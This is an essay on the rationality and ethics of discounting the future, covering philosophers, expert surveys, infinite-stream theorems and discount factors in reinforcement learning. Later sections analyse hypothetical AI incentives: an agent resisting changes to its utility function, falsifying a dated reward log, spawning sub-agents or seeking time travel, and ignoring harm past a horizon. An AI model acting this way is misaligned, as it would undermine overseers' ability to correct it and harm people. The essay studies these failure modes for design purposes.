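Even if rational preferences must not be arbitrary, it can be rational to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Podgorski explains that people who prefer chocolate usually enjoy it more, and enjoyment is a reason. This makes it difficult to defend impatience as a taste of the same kind. If a dessert would be just as enjoyable tomorrow, someone who wants it today only because today is sooner cannot give extra enjoyment as a reason.

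David Hume's account of desire offers a stronger defence. He held that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. He explicitly said that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good is not contrary to reason. On this view, a person needs no justification for being impatient.

Humeans can still object to preferences that conflict with one another, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples. Sullivan regards the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency too. Podgorski disagrees, because someone can prefer apples to oranges for no reason without contradicting any of their other preferences. The ban requires preferences to be justified, and anyone who thinks rationality requires only coherence can reject it.

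The disagreement about time preference therefore depends on a wider one about rationality, which Podgorski does not try to resolve. A drawback of the Humean position is that it implies Garfield isn't irrational either, because his preferences are coherent. Anyone who still finds them irrational believes that rationality requires more than coherence.

### From neutrality to a constant discount factor

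Economists usually accept discounting the future as rational if it is exponential. According to *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender, 2022), Samuelson and Ramsey both denied that people ought to discount this way. Economists adopted it as the rational standard after Strotz's proof, on the grounds that people who discount in other ways can be exploited.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* identifies a gap in this reasoning. The standard axioms for exponential discounting include stationarity, but a person can violate stationarity and still keep to her plans, as some of Halevy's students did. Such a person never reverses a preference in a way a trader could exploit.

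Stationarity also has little appeal of its own. Suppose a person prefers a three-day menu of fish, vegetables and fish to a menu of vegetables, fish and vegetables. Stationarity requires her to keep that preference if both menus follow a day of fish. If she dislikes having fish two days running, she will switch to the menu that starts with vegetables, and that does not seem irrational.

The paper then offers a new justification for stationarity by separating two kinds of neutrality. Under tensed neutrality, an agent's preferences do not depend on which moment is the present. Under tenseless neutrality, they do not depend on the calendar date. The derivation has four steps:

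1. Tensed neutrality gives time consistency, because only the evaluation time moves while the rewards keep their dates.
2. Tenseless neutrality gives time invariance, because the evaluation time and the rewards all move together and only the calendar dates change.
3. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, as Halevy proved.
4. Stationarity and the usual axioms for utility imply an exponential discount function.

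This is a weaker neutrality than the one Rawls defended. A very impatient exponential agent meets both conditions but still takes a smaller reward now over a larger one tomorrow, the kind of choice Rawls rejected. The conditions allow this because they do not limit how much the time between two rewards may count, so the discount rate could be zero, very high or negative.

Callender argues that economists and neutralist philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Both hold that a preference should not change merely because time has passed, and exponential discounting meets this condition because its comparisons don't depend on the present moment. They still disagree about whether the time between two outcomes can be a reason to prefer the earlier one.

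Deriving a rate of zero would require a stricter condition, under which that gap does not count at all. In the paper's example, a person who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to choose a red car in a hundred years over a blue car today. A Humean has no grounds for imposing this condition, because an impatient person's preferences can be coherent. The paper concludes that Humeans can require the exponential form, but probably nothing more.

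Each kind of neutrality faces its own objections. One objection to the tensed kind is that people's tastes can change without any mistake. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee has no duty to honour the old preference. The risk of exploitation may also be small. An agent that discounts by 5% at every step except one, where it discounts by 4.99%, can lose only to a trader who knows about that step and is ready to take advantage of it.

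One objection to the tenseless kind is that dates matter to people, who have birthdays, deadlines and a limited lifespan. The philosopher Katie Steele suggests treating the date as part of the outcome, so that Strotz's birthday champagne is a different good from champagne a week later. This preserves time invariance but makes it much less demanding, because almost any preference about dates could be moved into the utility function the same way.

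### Weaker ties to one's later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave a reason other than distance in time for caring less about one's own distant future. He argued that what matters in survival is the psychological links between a person at one time and at another, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. He called the strength of these direct links connectedness. A person usually has fewer links to their self in 40 years than to their self next week. If concern for one's future rests on these links, Parfit argued, it need not be irrational to care less when they are weaker.

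Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer 50 years later. He suggested that the boy's attitude to his later self resembles an attitude to another person, and that imposing great suffering on that self may be morally wrong for the same reason that it is wrong to impose it on someone else.

One objection is that the later pain will be entirely the boy's own, however much he has changed, so he should care about it fully. Parfit's answer depends on his theory of personal identity, which many philosophers reject. Even if the theory is right, it does not support pure time preference, because an illness or a religious conversion can break many psychological links within a month, while a settled adult may change little in ten years. Someone who followed Parfit would discount for psychological change and use time only as a rough guide to it. Psychologists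 have tested whether people who feel closer to their later selves are more patient, but those experiments study how people think about the future, so a positive result would not show that their impatience was justified.

### Duties to people nearer in time

A person who discounts their own future bears the losses themselves, but when a government discounts the welfare of later generations, the losses fall on other people. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that it is wrong to give people less because they will be born later, just as it is wrong to do so because of their race or gender, since none of these facts makes a person less needy or less deserving.

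People who discount the welfare of later generations can reply that they do not think later people matter less. Parents may put their own child first without believing that the child is worth more than a stranger's. Beard and Kaczmarek describe how Andreas Mogensen extends this thought to generations. An individual has no special tie to most people in the next generation, but that generation as a whole consists of the present generation's children, and later generations are more and more distantly related. People alive now may therefore have a stronger duty, as a group, to the next generation than to later ones. Mogensen accepts that this discounts for distance in the family tree, which only roughly follows distance in time.

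Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger claim that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone in a bunker who can deactivate only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in 70 years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would stop the first missile.

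Surveys give mixed evidence about how widespread this intuition is. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years to be equally bad. But Lloyd points to other answers in the same study. The median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, which would save ten more people in total. Frederick suspected that asking people to make such trade-offs could itself suggest to them that future lives should count for less.

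To explain why nearness might matter, Lloyd considers all the events that a person can still affect at a given moment. No one can affect the past, so this set shrinks as time passes. The person in the bunker shares almost all of it with the victims of the first missile, who will die in five days. When the second missile strikes, its victims will be unable to affect the previous 70 years of events. Lloyd proposes that sharing responsibility for the same events is a relationship that can create special duties, as friendship and nationality are often thought to do.

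The comparison with friendship is not very convincing, because friends have a history with each other, while two people who could affect the same events may never interact. Lloyd also gives no general definition of how much two people's sets of events overlap, which is difficult to give if the future has no end. Because the argument relies on shared responsibility, it gives no extra weight to nearby victims who cannot have moral duties, such as animals.

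Lloyd thinks duties to later people weaken with distance in time but never disappear. Assuming the duty to save people grows in proportion to their number, a steady decline of 1.5% a year would mean that saving one person today outweighs saving a billion people 1,400 years from now, which he finds extremely implausible. In his view, we have a general duty to save people at any distance, and nearness strengthens it, so the discount function should level off above zero.

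A function with this shape is time-inconsistent if delays are always measured from the present. Suppose the weight of a life t years away is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, and an agent can save either 10 people in 20 years or 12 people in 25 years. The 10 people count for about 5.6 and the 12 for about 6.4, so the agent plans to save the 12. Twenty years later, the 10 people count for 10 and the 12 for about 9.5, so it saves the 10 instead. Lloyd accepts this result and says the agent would have a moral reason to bind itself in advance.

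### How experts divide

Drupp and colleagues asked experts on public discounting which rate of pure time preference an international organisation should use. Among the 180 who answered, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% a year, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. An outcome 100 years away keeps about 61% of its weight at a rate of 0.5% and about 33% at 1.1%. About 38% of the experts chose a rate between zero and 0.1%, so Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 claim that there is broad agreement on a rate at or near zero.

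These figures may overstate support for pure time preference. The question gave "utility discount rate" as an alternative name, and some economists include the risk of catastrophe in that rate. Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1%, for example, is entirely an allowance for the risk of human extinction. The results also depend on who replied. Drupp and colleagues identified 627 potential experts from publications in leading economics journals, and about 30% of them gave numerical answers, although checks found no systematic bias in the overall discount rates these respondents recommended.

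Philosophers are more hostile to pure time preference. Toby Ord, whom Lloyd quotes, says they are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate for society. But Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) put the questions from the economists' survey to philosophers who specialise in discounting and found strong support for an overall discount rate of 2%, which most economists also accept (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*). Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

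We can infer little about pure time preference from an overall discount rate of 2%, because the rate also allows for growth. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, someone who sets pure time preference at zero and expects growth of 2% a year arrives at 2%. So does someone who sets it at 1% and expects growth of 1%. Nesje and colleagues warn that agreement on the overall rate hides important differences over the ethics of welfare across generations.

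### Yudkowsky's case against discount rates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Against Discount Rates* (2008) that pure time preference should be zero. He has no objection to discounting for inflation, lost investment returns or possible catastrophes. But he says that treating clean water for a poor family in 2008 as 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009 is like racial discrimination. He also argues that even a modest discount rate looks extreme when compounded over long periods. At 5% a year, it would be worth saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result.

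Another of Yudkowsky's examples applies discounting to the past. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in 1600, 408 years before Yudkowsky wrote. He argues that anyone who discounts at 5% a year should be willing to burn 1,226,786,652 people today (1/0.95⁴⁰⁸) to save Bruno.

The number depends heavily on the rate. At 0.5% a year, the median in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, about eight people today would count for as much as Bruno, and at 0.1% only one or two would. The example makes a rate of 5% look absurd but is a much weaker objection to the rates most specialists recommend. Bruno's fame may also affect people's reactions. One commenter found the example troubling only after imagining saving an unknown peasant from pneumonia instead.

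The example also may not apply to everyone who discounts the future, because someone could give less weight to the past too. Commenters pointed out that people do not care much about their ancestors. An exponential agent with one fixed list of weights for all dates would give 1600 far more weight than 2008, but it could never act on that preference.

An agent that discounts the future would give past outcomes far more weight than present ones, and it could act on that ranking if time travel were possible. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with the argument that an AI with a 5% discount rate would therefore have an almost unlimited incentive to look for a way into the past. Commenters replied that an agent with no time preference could have a similar incentive if its resources grew exponentially, since it would gain a great deal by starting earlier. An agent that thought it had no hope of reaching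 the past would have better uses for its time.

The main economic objection in the comments is that people reveal their time preference when they borrow and lend. The commenter argued that if people accept $1.05 next year in place of $1 today, it is not absurd to say they care 5% more about today. But under the Ramsey rule, economic growth alone can produce a 5% interest rate, so we cannot infer from the interest rate alone that people have any pure time preference.

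Yudkowsky also criticises AI developers who avoid problems with an endless future by making an AI ignore everything after 1,000 years. Such an AI, he says, would have no reason to avoid actions that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A commenter answered that people living in year 1,000 would not want to be in a galaxy about to explode, so an AI that served their wishes would prevent the explosion. This reply works only if the AI counts those people's wishes about the years after its cutoff, and even then it protects those years only as far as people before the cutoff care about them.

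### Agents that do not age

Natural selection may explain much of human impatience, since an animal that waits for food may die before it can eat. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that animals of many species are impatient too, and that some greed and short-sightedness is an advantage in an unpredictable environment.

In one model, people have no pure time preference but face a yearly risk m of dying and a yearly risk M of human extinction. Someone who cares only about their own consumption gives consumption t years from now a weight of (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, this person behaves as if discounting at about 1.1% a year. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family whose size stays constant, discounts only at the extinction risk of 0.1%, because births make up for deaths. Evolution would favour a rate between these two, since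 a child carries only about half of each parent's genes.

These explanations account for how people could have become impatient, but they do not justify that impatience once the risks have been counted. They also do not fit an artificial agent well, because it does not age or have children that share half its genes. Its operators may shut it down or replace it, but how much this matters depends on its goal. If the goal is to collect reward while it runs, the agent loses every later reward when it is shut down early. If the goal is clean water in 2100, the water matters just as much whether or not the agent is still running, though the agent may have less chance to help if it is shut down.

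Parfit's argument also fits artificial agents poorly. If an agent's program and goals stay the same, it may be as closely linked to its self in 50 years as to its self tomorrow, but retraining could break those links in an afternoon. Weaker links might give an agent a reason to discount its own later welfare, if it has any, but not the welfare of the people it serves.

The risk of human extinction does give an artificial agent a reason to count later outcomes for less, because those outcomes may never happen. A designer might allow for this risk by lowering the agent's discount factor, but this causes a problem if the agent can affect the risk. Halving an extinction risk of 0.2% a year would raise humanity's expected future from about 500 years to about 1,000. If the designer has built the original risk into a fixed factor of 0.998 and left it out of the agent's model of the world, the agent's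 estimates will not include the benefit of reducing it. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore limit this kind of discounting to background risk that does not depend on the decision being made.

Growiec and Prettner describe a similar effect in people. People who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

Whether an agent's preferences are rational is a separate question from whether its designers were right to give it those preferences. If Hume is right, neither an impatient person nor an artificial agent that prefers sooner rewards is making a mistake. But the agent's designers chose its discount rate, so if they let it make decisions that affect other people, they owe a justification to those who end up worse off.

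Whether discounting is justified depends on whom the agent serves. If it manages one person's savings, that person's impatience is a reason to spend earlier, much as it would be for a human adviser. If it decides which towns get flood defences, Caney's objection applies, and the designers would have to defend any pure time preference to the people who get less protection because they will live later. The designers could appeal to special obligations to descendants, but those obligations belong to the citizens on whose behalf the agent acts, since the agent has no descendants of its own.

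Setting the rate to zero would avoid Caney's objection, but it does not always determine what an agent should do, because the total value of every option may be infinite in an endless future.

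## Equal weight for all times in an endless future

Suppose one policy earns an agent 2 points at every step, another earns it 1 point at every step, and the task never ends. The first policy is better at every step, but both totals are infinite, so an agent that just adds up its rewards has no reason to prefer it.

Any discount factor below 1 restores the obvious ranking of the two policies. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 200 and 100 points. But discount factors can disagree when the rewards come at different times. Suppose the agent can have 1 point per step from now on, or nothing for 100 steps and then 2 points per step forever. Waiting is worth more if 2γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above about 0.993. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore takes the 1 point per step, while one with γ = 0.999 waits. Both factors make the sums finite, so the need for finite sums is no reason to prefer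 one over the other.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that researchers adopted a fixed discount factor for practical reasons and never established that it suits general-purpose agents. He derives a more flexible rule from seven axioms. The factor can vary with the situation and action, and can even exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. But one of the axioms is a mild form of impatience, so he assumes some extra concern for the near future rather than proving it rational.

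### Two conditions that conflict

Someone who rejects discounting would want a ranking of endless reward streams to meet two conditions. The first, finite anonymity, requires that rearranging the rewards of finitely many steps does not change a stream's rank. The second, strong Pareto, requires that a stream rank above another if it is at least as good at every step and better at one or more. Economists usually treat each step as a generation, but Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, notes that the same conditions describe a single, perfectly patient agent. The ranking should also be transitive and complete, meaning that it can compare any two streams.

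Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking can meet both conditions. He measured the distance between two streams as the largest difference between them at any one step. Continuity then means that if every stream in a series ties with x and the series converges to z, z must also tie with x.

The conflict appears in a stream that pays 0 at the first step and pays every fraction from 0 to 1 at some later step. We can rearrange 101 of its rewards so that the first step gets 1, the step that had 1 gets 0.99, the step that had 0.99 gets 0.98, and so on down to the step that had 0.01, which gets 0. By finite anonymity, the new stream ties with the old one. The first step has gained 1, and no other step has changed by more than 0.01. Repeating this with gaps of 0.001, then 0.0001, and so on produces streams that come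 as close as we like to the original with its first reward raised from 0 to 1. Continuity therefore requires this improved stream to tie with the original, but strong Pareto requires it to rank higher.

Even without requiring continuity, no function that assigns each infinite stream a real number can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved this in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*. The result holds even if each step has only two possible rewards, according to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020).

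There are not enough real numbers to supply the scores such a measure would need. Suppose each step is labeled with a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every fraction in that range is used. For any number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream that pays 1 at steps whose fraction is below r and 0 elsewhere. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream with a single 0 raised to 1. Strong Pareto requires S⁺(r) to score higher than S(r), which leaves a gap between their scores.

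If s is larger than r, S(s) has a reward of 1 at infinitely many steps where S(r) has 0. By swapping at most two rewards in S⁺(r), we can make it no better than S(s) at any step and worse at some. The gap for s must then lie entirely above the gap for r, so no two gaps overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the gaps cannot all exist.

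A numerical measure can exist if some improvements need not raise its value. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require one stream to rank above another if it is no worse at any step and better at all but finitely many. They prove that a measure can satisfy both this requirement and anonymity exactly when the set of possible rewards has no subset ordered like the integers, which continue endlessly in both directions. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition, but the full range from 0 to 1 does not. Rewards stored on a computer with limited precision also meet it because they can take only finitely many values.

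One measure that weights all times equally, defined for positive whole-number rewards, is very pessimistic. It ranks the stream with fewer 1s higher, breaks ties by the number of 2s, and so on, stopping at the lowest reward that occurs infinitely often. It therefore ranks 2 points forever above a single 1 followed by 100 points forever, and ties 1 point forever with a stream that alternates between 1 and 100.

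### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying anonymity and strong Pareto exist, though they are neither continuous nor expressible as numbers. He began with a partial ranking in which one stream beats another if rearranging finitely many of its rewards makes it at least as good at every step and better at some. This leaves most pairs unranked. To rank the rest, he used the axiom of choice, the set theory principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking.

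Zame showed that a principle of this strength is unavoidable. Almost all of economics needs only the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory and the weaker axiom of dependent choice, which allows an endless series of choices, each depending on the one before. One can neither prove nor disprove from these axioms that there is a complete, transitive and anonymous ranking that also ranks a stream higher when it is better at every step. Any such ranking would produce a set of real numbers with no well-defined length, but the logician Robert Solovay had already constructed a model in which these axioms hold and every set of real numbers has a length.

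Zame also proved that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved a similar result for streams of 0s and 1s by a different method. The only improvements he required a ranking to register were those at infinitely many steps. He proved that an anonymous ranking of this kind either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description.

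Lauwers's proof shows that a complete ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers. Every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. The name refers to Frank Ramsey, who also condemned discounting, and Lauwers remarks on the tension between Ramsey's two legacies.

*Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) disproves Zame's claim that any ranking that treats times equally must lack a strict preference between almost all pairs of streams. It slightly changes Svensson's construction to produce a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions and has a strict preference between almost all pairs. Zame's theorems about the axiom of choice still hold, so a programmer could not implement this ranking.

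### Rules that designers can use

These theorems concern rankings of all possible streams. A designer can avoid them by leaving some pairs unranked, ignoring some improvements, or considering only the streams that can arise in a particular task.

One simple option is a fixed lifetime, with equal weight for every step up to a cutoff and none afterwards. This is time-consistent, but Lattimore and Hutter object that the designer must know the agent's lifetime in advance. The agent also has no reason to avoid harm just after the cutoff, as in Yudkowsky's example of the exploding galaxy. If it is still running by then, all its options are worth zero, so its objective doesn't rank them.

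Lattimore and Hutter also discuss dropping the discount function and allowing only environments in which later rewards become small enough. The environment can then represent risks and preferences about timing in more detail than a list of weights could. But this excludes the choice between 2 points per step forever and 1 point per step forever, because those rewards never shrink.

The average reward is the total reward over the first n steps divided by n, in the limit as n grows. It treats all times equally and correctly ranks 2 points per step above 1 point per step. However, rewards in any finite period do not affect it. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 point per step thereafter has the same average as one that earns 1 point per step from the start. If operators shut both agents down after two million steps, the agent that started late would have earned half as much.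 The averages would be the same even if that agent lost 1,000 points at each of the first million steps.

Bias optimality, a common refinement, compares policies with the same average reward by how much reward they gain or lose before settling at that average. This would favour the agent that starts immediately. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) treats average and discounted reward as special cases of a wider family of such criteria.

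The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead. One stream overtakes another if its lead eventually stays above some positive amount. An agent that starts earning immediately stays a million points ahead of one that starts a million steps later, so this criterion does penalise delay. But it cannot compare the streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because each is ahead by one point after every other step. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proved that no real-valued function preserves the criterion's rankings, so it cannot be turned into a numerical measure either.

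Loosening the criterion can bring impatience back. Lauwers considers a rule that ranks one stream higher if its running total is ahead at every step, however small the lead becomes. This rule ranks a stream that gives 1 point immediately above one that gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, although both add up to 1.

### Discount factors close to 1

A policy is Blackwell optimal, named after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy always exists in a task with finitely many situations and actions, and it also maximises average reward. An agent following it will wait a million steps to get 10.01 points instead of taking 10 immediately, because waiting is better for every discount factor above some threshold less than 1.

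It still does not treat times exactly equally. It prefers 10 points now to 10 points later, because γ is always below 1. A ranking of this kind, which Zame calls the patient limit, does not satisfy anonymity, although he lists it among those that do. By his own definition, it ranks a point at one step above a point at the next.

In practice, it is hard to choose a discount factor γ that is close enough to 1. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for 1 point immediately and going right for 2 points five steps later. If both routes take the same time to return to the start, the agent should go right whenever γ is above about 0.87. If the 2 points took 1,000 steps to arrive, γ would have to be above about 0.9993. The designer may not know how long actions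 take to pay off, so any fixed γ could be too low.

Raising γ to be safe makes learning harder, because each round of updates may remove a smaller share of the error in the agent's estimates. Cutting the error to 1% of its original size can take 459 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 with γ = 0.9999. Naik and colleagues add that most programs that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

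A task with infinitely many situations may have no Blackwell-optimal policy. In the earlier example, the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and the agent can collect it only once. An agent with γ = 0.9 does best to collect at step 3, one with γ = 0.999 at step 31, and one with γ = 0.99999 at step 316. As γ approaches 1, the best step keeps moving later, so no policy is best for all values of γ close to 1.

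The overtaking criterion also fails here, because collecting one step later always overtakes collecting now. The agent therefore always has a reason to keep waiting, even though never collecting is the worst policy. Under average reward, all policies tie at zero, including never collecting.

### Discounting when the agent cannot represent every policy

Naik and colleagues make a separate objection to discounting in tasks that never end. In the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any situation. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately for each situation. Large tasks have too many situations for this, so designers use function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, determines the action in every situation. The formula can represent only some policies, and perhaps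 none of them is best in every situation.

For example, suppose that an agent alternates between situations A and B but cannot tell them apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. Going up earns 3 points in A and nothing in B, while going down earns nothing in A and 2 points in B. With γ = 0.5, always going up or down has these values:

| Policy | Value starting from A | Value starting from B | Average reward per step |
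|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always down | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Going up is better from A, but going down is better from B. Choosing at random does not help, because any increase in the chance of going up raises the value from A and lowers the value from B. To select a policy, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each starting situation.

Naik and colleagues consider weighting each situation by the share of time that the agent spends in it. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each, so going up scores (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and going down scores (1.33 + 2.67)/2 = 2, twice their average rewards. In general, this score is the average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Every discount factor therefore gives the same ranking of policies, and Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly. Other discount functions that depend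 only on delay also give this ranking, provided their weights have a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic discounting.

Ordinary discounted programs, however, usually choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in the current situation, as the agent choosing between left and right does. γ therefore affects what they do, and they do not necessarily maximise average reward.

The claim in the title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is too strong. If the designer specifies a starting situation and asks for the highest discounted return from there, each policy has a single score, so the agent has a well-defined objective. Naik and colleagues reject this option because it puts too much weight on the beginning of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to its starting situation. This may make it a bad objective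 for endless tasks, but maximising it is still an optimisation problem.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the argument about function approximation and the warning that learning is slow when γ is close to 1. It also applies average reward to omega-regular objectives, which specify patterns of behaviour over an endless run, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Maximising average reward removes the need to choose γ, but the agent still has no reason to avoid a long delay unless the designer adds another criterion.

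### Weights that follow the agent's age

Power-law discounting keeps the sums of weighted rewards finite without giving the agent a fixed horizon. A reward at step t has weight t^−β, where t counts from the agent's first step and β is above 1. Because each date keeps the same weight throughout the agent's life, the agent is time-consistent.

With β = 2, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total weight from step k onwards is about 1/k, and the total from step 2k onwards is about 1/(2k), so an agent at step k has about half of its remaining weight in the next k steps. At step 100 that means the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000 the next 1,000. A lower β makes the agent more far-sighted at every step. With β = 1.1, an agent at step 100 has to look more than 100,000 steps ahead to cover half of its remaining weight.

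Suppose an agent with β = 2 can have 10 points now or 15 points in 20 steps. At step 10, the later reward is worth 15 × (10/30)² ≈ 1.7 points to it, so it takes the 10 points. At step 100, the later reward is worth 15 × (100/120)² ≈ 10.4 points, so it waits. At its first step, the agent could have predicted both choices and would have approved of them.

When Lamont and colleagues tested this kind of discounting in their planner, they had to simulate 100,000 possible futures for each decision instead of 10,000. As the agent aged, the weights became so small that the search's exploration term overwhelmed the differences in value. Dividing all the weights by the current step's weight should reduce this problem without changing which policy is best.

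A more serious drawback is that a young agent gives the future little weight. With β = 2, the weights of all steps add up to about 1.64, so the first step has about 61% of the total. At that step, the agent would rather have 1 point immediately than 1 point at every later step forever. A designer could make the agent far-sighted from the beginning by starting the count at 1,000 instead of 1. Its patience would then depend on that starting number and on whether the count continues or resets when someone restarts the program.

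## What an agent counts as now

Under power-law discounting, an agent's patience depends on where its count of steps begins. For any discount function D(t), a designer has to decide which moment counts as t = 0, how long that moment lasts, and which clock measures the delay.

### Delays and calendar dates

An agent can measure delays from the present, so the point of zero delay moves forward as time passes. It can instead give each calendar date a fixed weight, so the zero point stays at the date the designer chose.

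Under exponential discounting, both methods lead to the same choices about the future, because the ratio between the weights of any two future dates is the same under both. At 10% a year, a reward in year 85 has 59% of the weight of one in year 80 by either method.

The two methods weight the past differently. If an agent with fixed dates counts from year 0, in year 70 it gives year 0 a weight of 1 and its own year a weight of only about 0.0006. This doesn't affect its choices as long as it can't change anything in year 0. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks what such an agent would do if it thought there was a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible.

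He argues that after about 70 years, the agent would do best to search for a way back to year 0 and do everything it wants to do there. To the agent, a point in year 70 is worth about 0.0006, while a 0.1% chance of a point in year 0 is worth 0.001. If the weight falls by exactly 10% each year, the search becomes the better option after 66 years. The search would be consistent with the agent's plan, because in year 0 it would already want its later self to do this.

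The search starts sooner at higher discount rates. Armstrong notes that some proposed agents have rates of 90% per second, either to make their sums converge or to keep their horizons short. If such an agent discounted from a fixed date, the present would have a weight of 0.1% three seconds after that date.

In this example the weights start in year 0. If the designer lets them keep rising into the past, the agent has a reason to start searching immediately, because the earliest moments of the universe have by far the greatest weight. One commenter added that evidence that the universe is older would make the search more valuable, and any chance of an infinite past could make the search's expected value infinite.

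### Armstrong's repair

Armstrong proposes reducing the weights on past dates at regular intervals, or even continuously. The designer could set them to zero or make them shrink with distance into the past, as they do with distance into the future. The weights on future dates stay the same, so the agent's ranking of future outcomes doesn't change.

The proposal relies on a form of corrigibility in which designers can change the agent's utility function and compensate it, in utility, for what the change makes it lose. In year 70, nearly everything the agent could hope to gain, as measured by its old weights, lies in the past. Without compensation, it would have a strong reason to resist the change.

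If the designer set the past weights to zero once a year, no past date could count for more than about 1.11 (1/0.9) times as much as the present. A search for time travel would then be worthwhile only if it had at least a 90% chance of success.

Armstrong points out that this does not fully remove the problem. The agent could create other agents to research time travel and return to the present day with extra resources. He suggests limiting this by capping how much utility the agent can have at any one moment and raising the cap for later dates. An agent that measures delays from the present has the same motive to create such agents, because it always gives the present the most weight.

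Several commenters questioned the example. One argued that the relevant probability is the chance that the agent's own search will succeed, which is much lower than the chance that time travel is possible. If a search had a one in 1,000 chance of success in a universe that allows time travel, the combined chance would be one in a million, and the agent would start searching after about 131 years instead of 66.

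Another commenter thought 0.1% was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A reply defended the proposal by saying that exponential discounting would eventually make up for any such gap, and guessed that 100 orders of magnitude might add 10,000 years. With discounting at 10% a year, they would add about 2,200 years. The reply is right that a tiny probability only postpones the search, but an agent that runs for a few decades would never reach that point.

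The same reply said that designers should not use discounting at all, and that an agent should instead reason about facts such as how wealthy people will be in the future. The repair is meant for designs that need discounting for practical reasons.

Even without time travel, fixed-date weights could cause trouble if an agent can change the record of past rewards. Suppose its objective is a weighted total of the entries in a dated log. In year 70, adding a false point to the entry for year 0 would raise the total about 1,600 times as much as earning a point that day. A designer could prevent this by making old entries impossible to change or by giving them no weight.

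### How long the present lasts

Whether the present lasts a second or an hour makes little difference under exponential discounting, because the weights decline smoothly. But quasi-hyperbolic discounting also multiplies the weight of every outcome after the present by β, so the length of the present can change which option the agent chooses.

Gan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks. If present bias alone explains the switch and utility is proportional to money, β must be below 0.4. This explanation also requires the present to last less than three weeks, because otherwise both payments in the second choice would count as immediate.

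Economists usually treat the present as one period of their model. Suppose an agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 can have 10 points today or 12 points in three days. If a period is one day, the later reward is worth 8.4 and the agent takes the 10 points. If a period is one week and both rewards fall within it, both get full weight and the agent waits. The modeller may have chosen the period only to match the available data.

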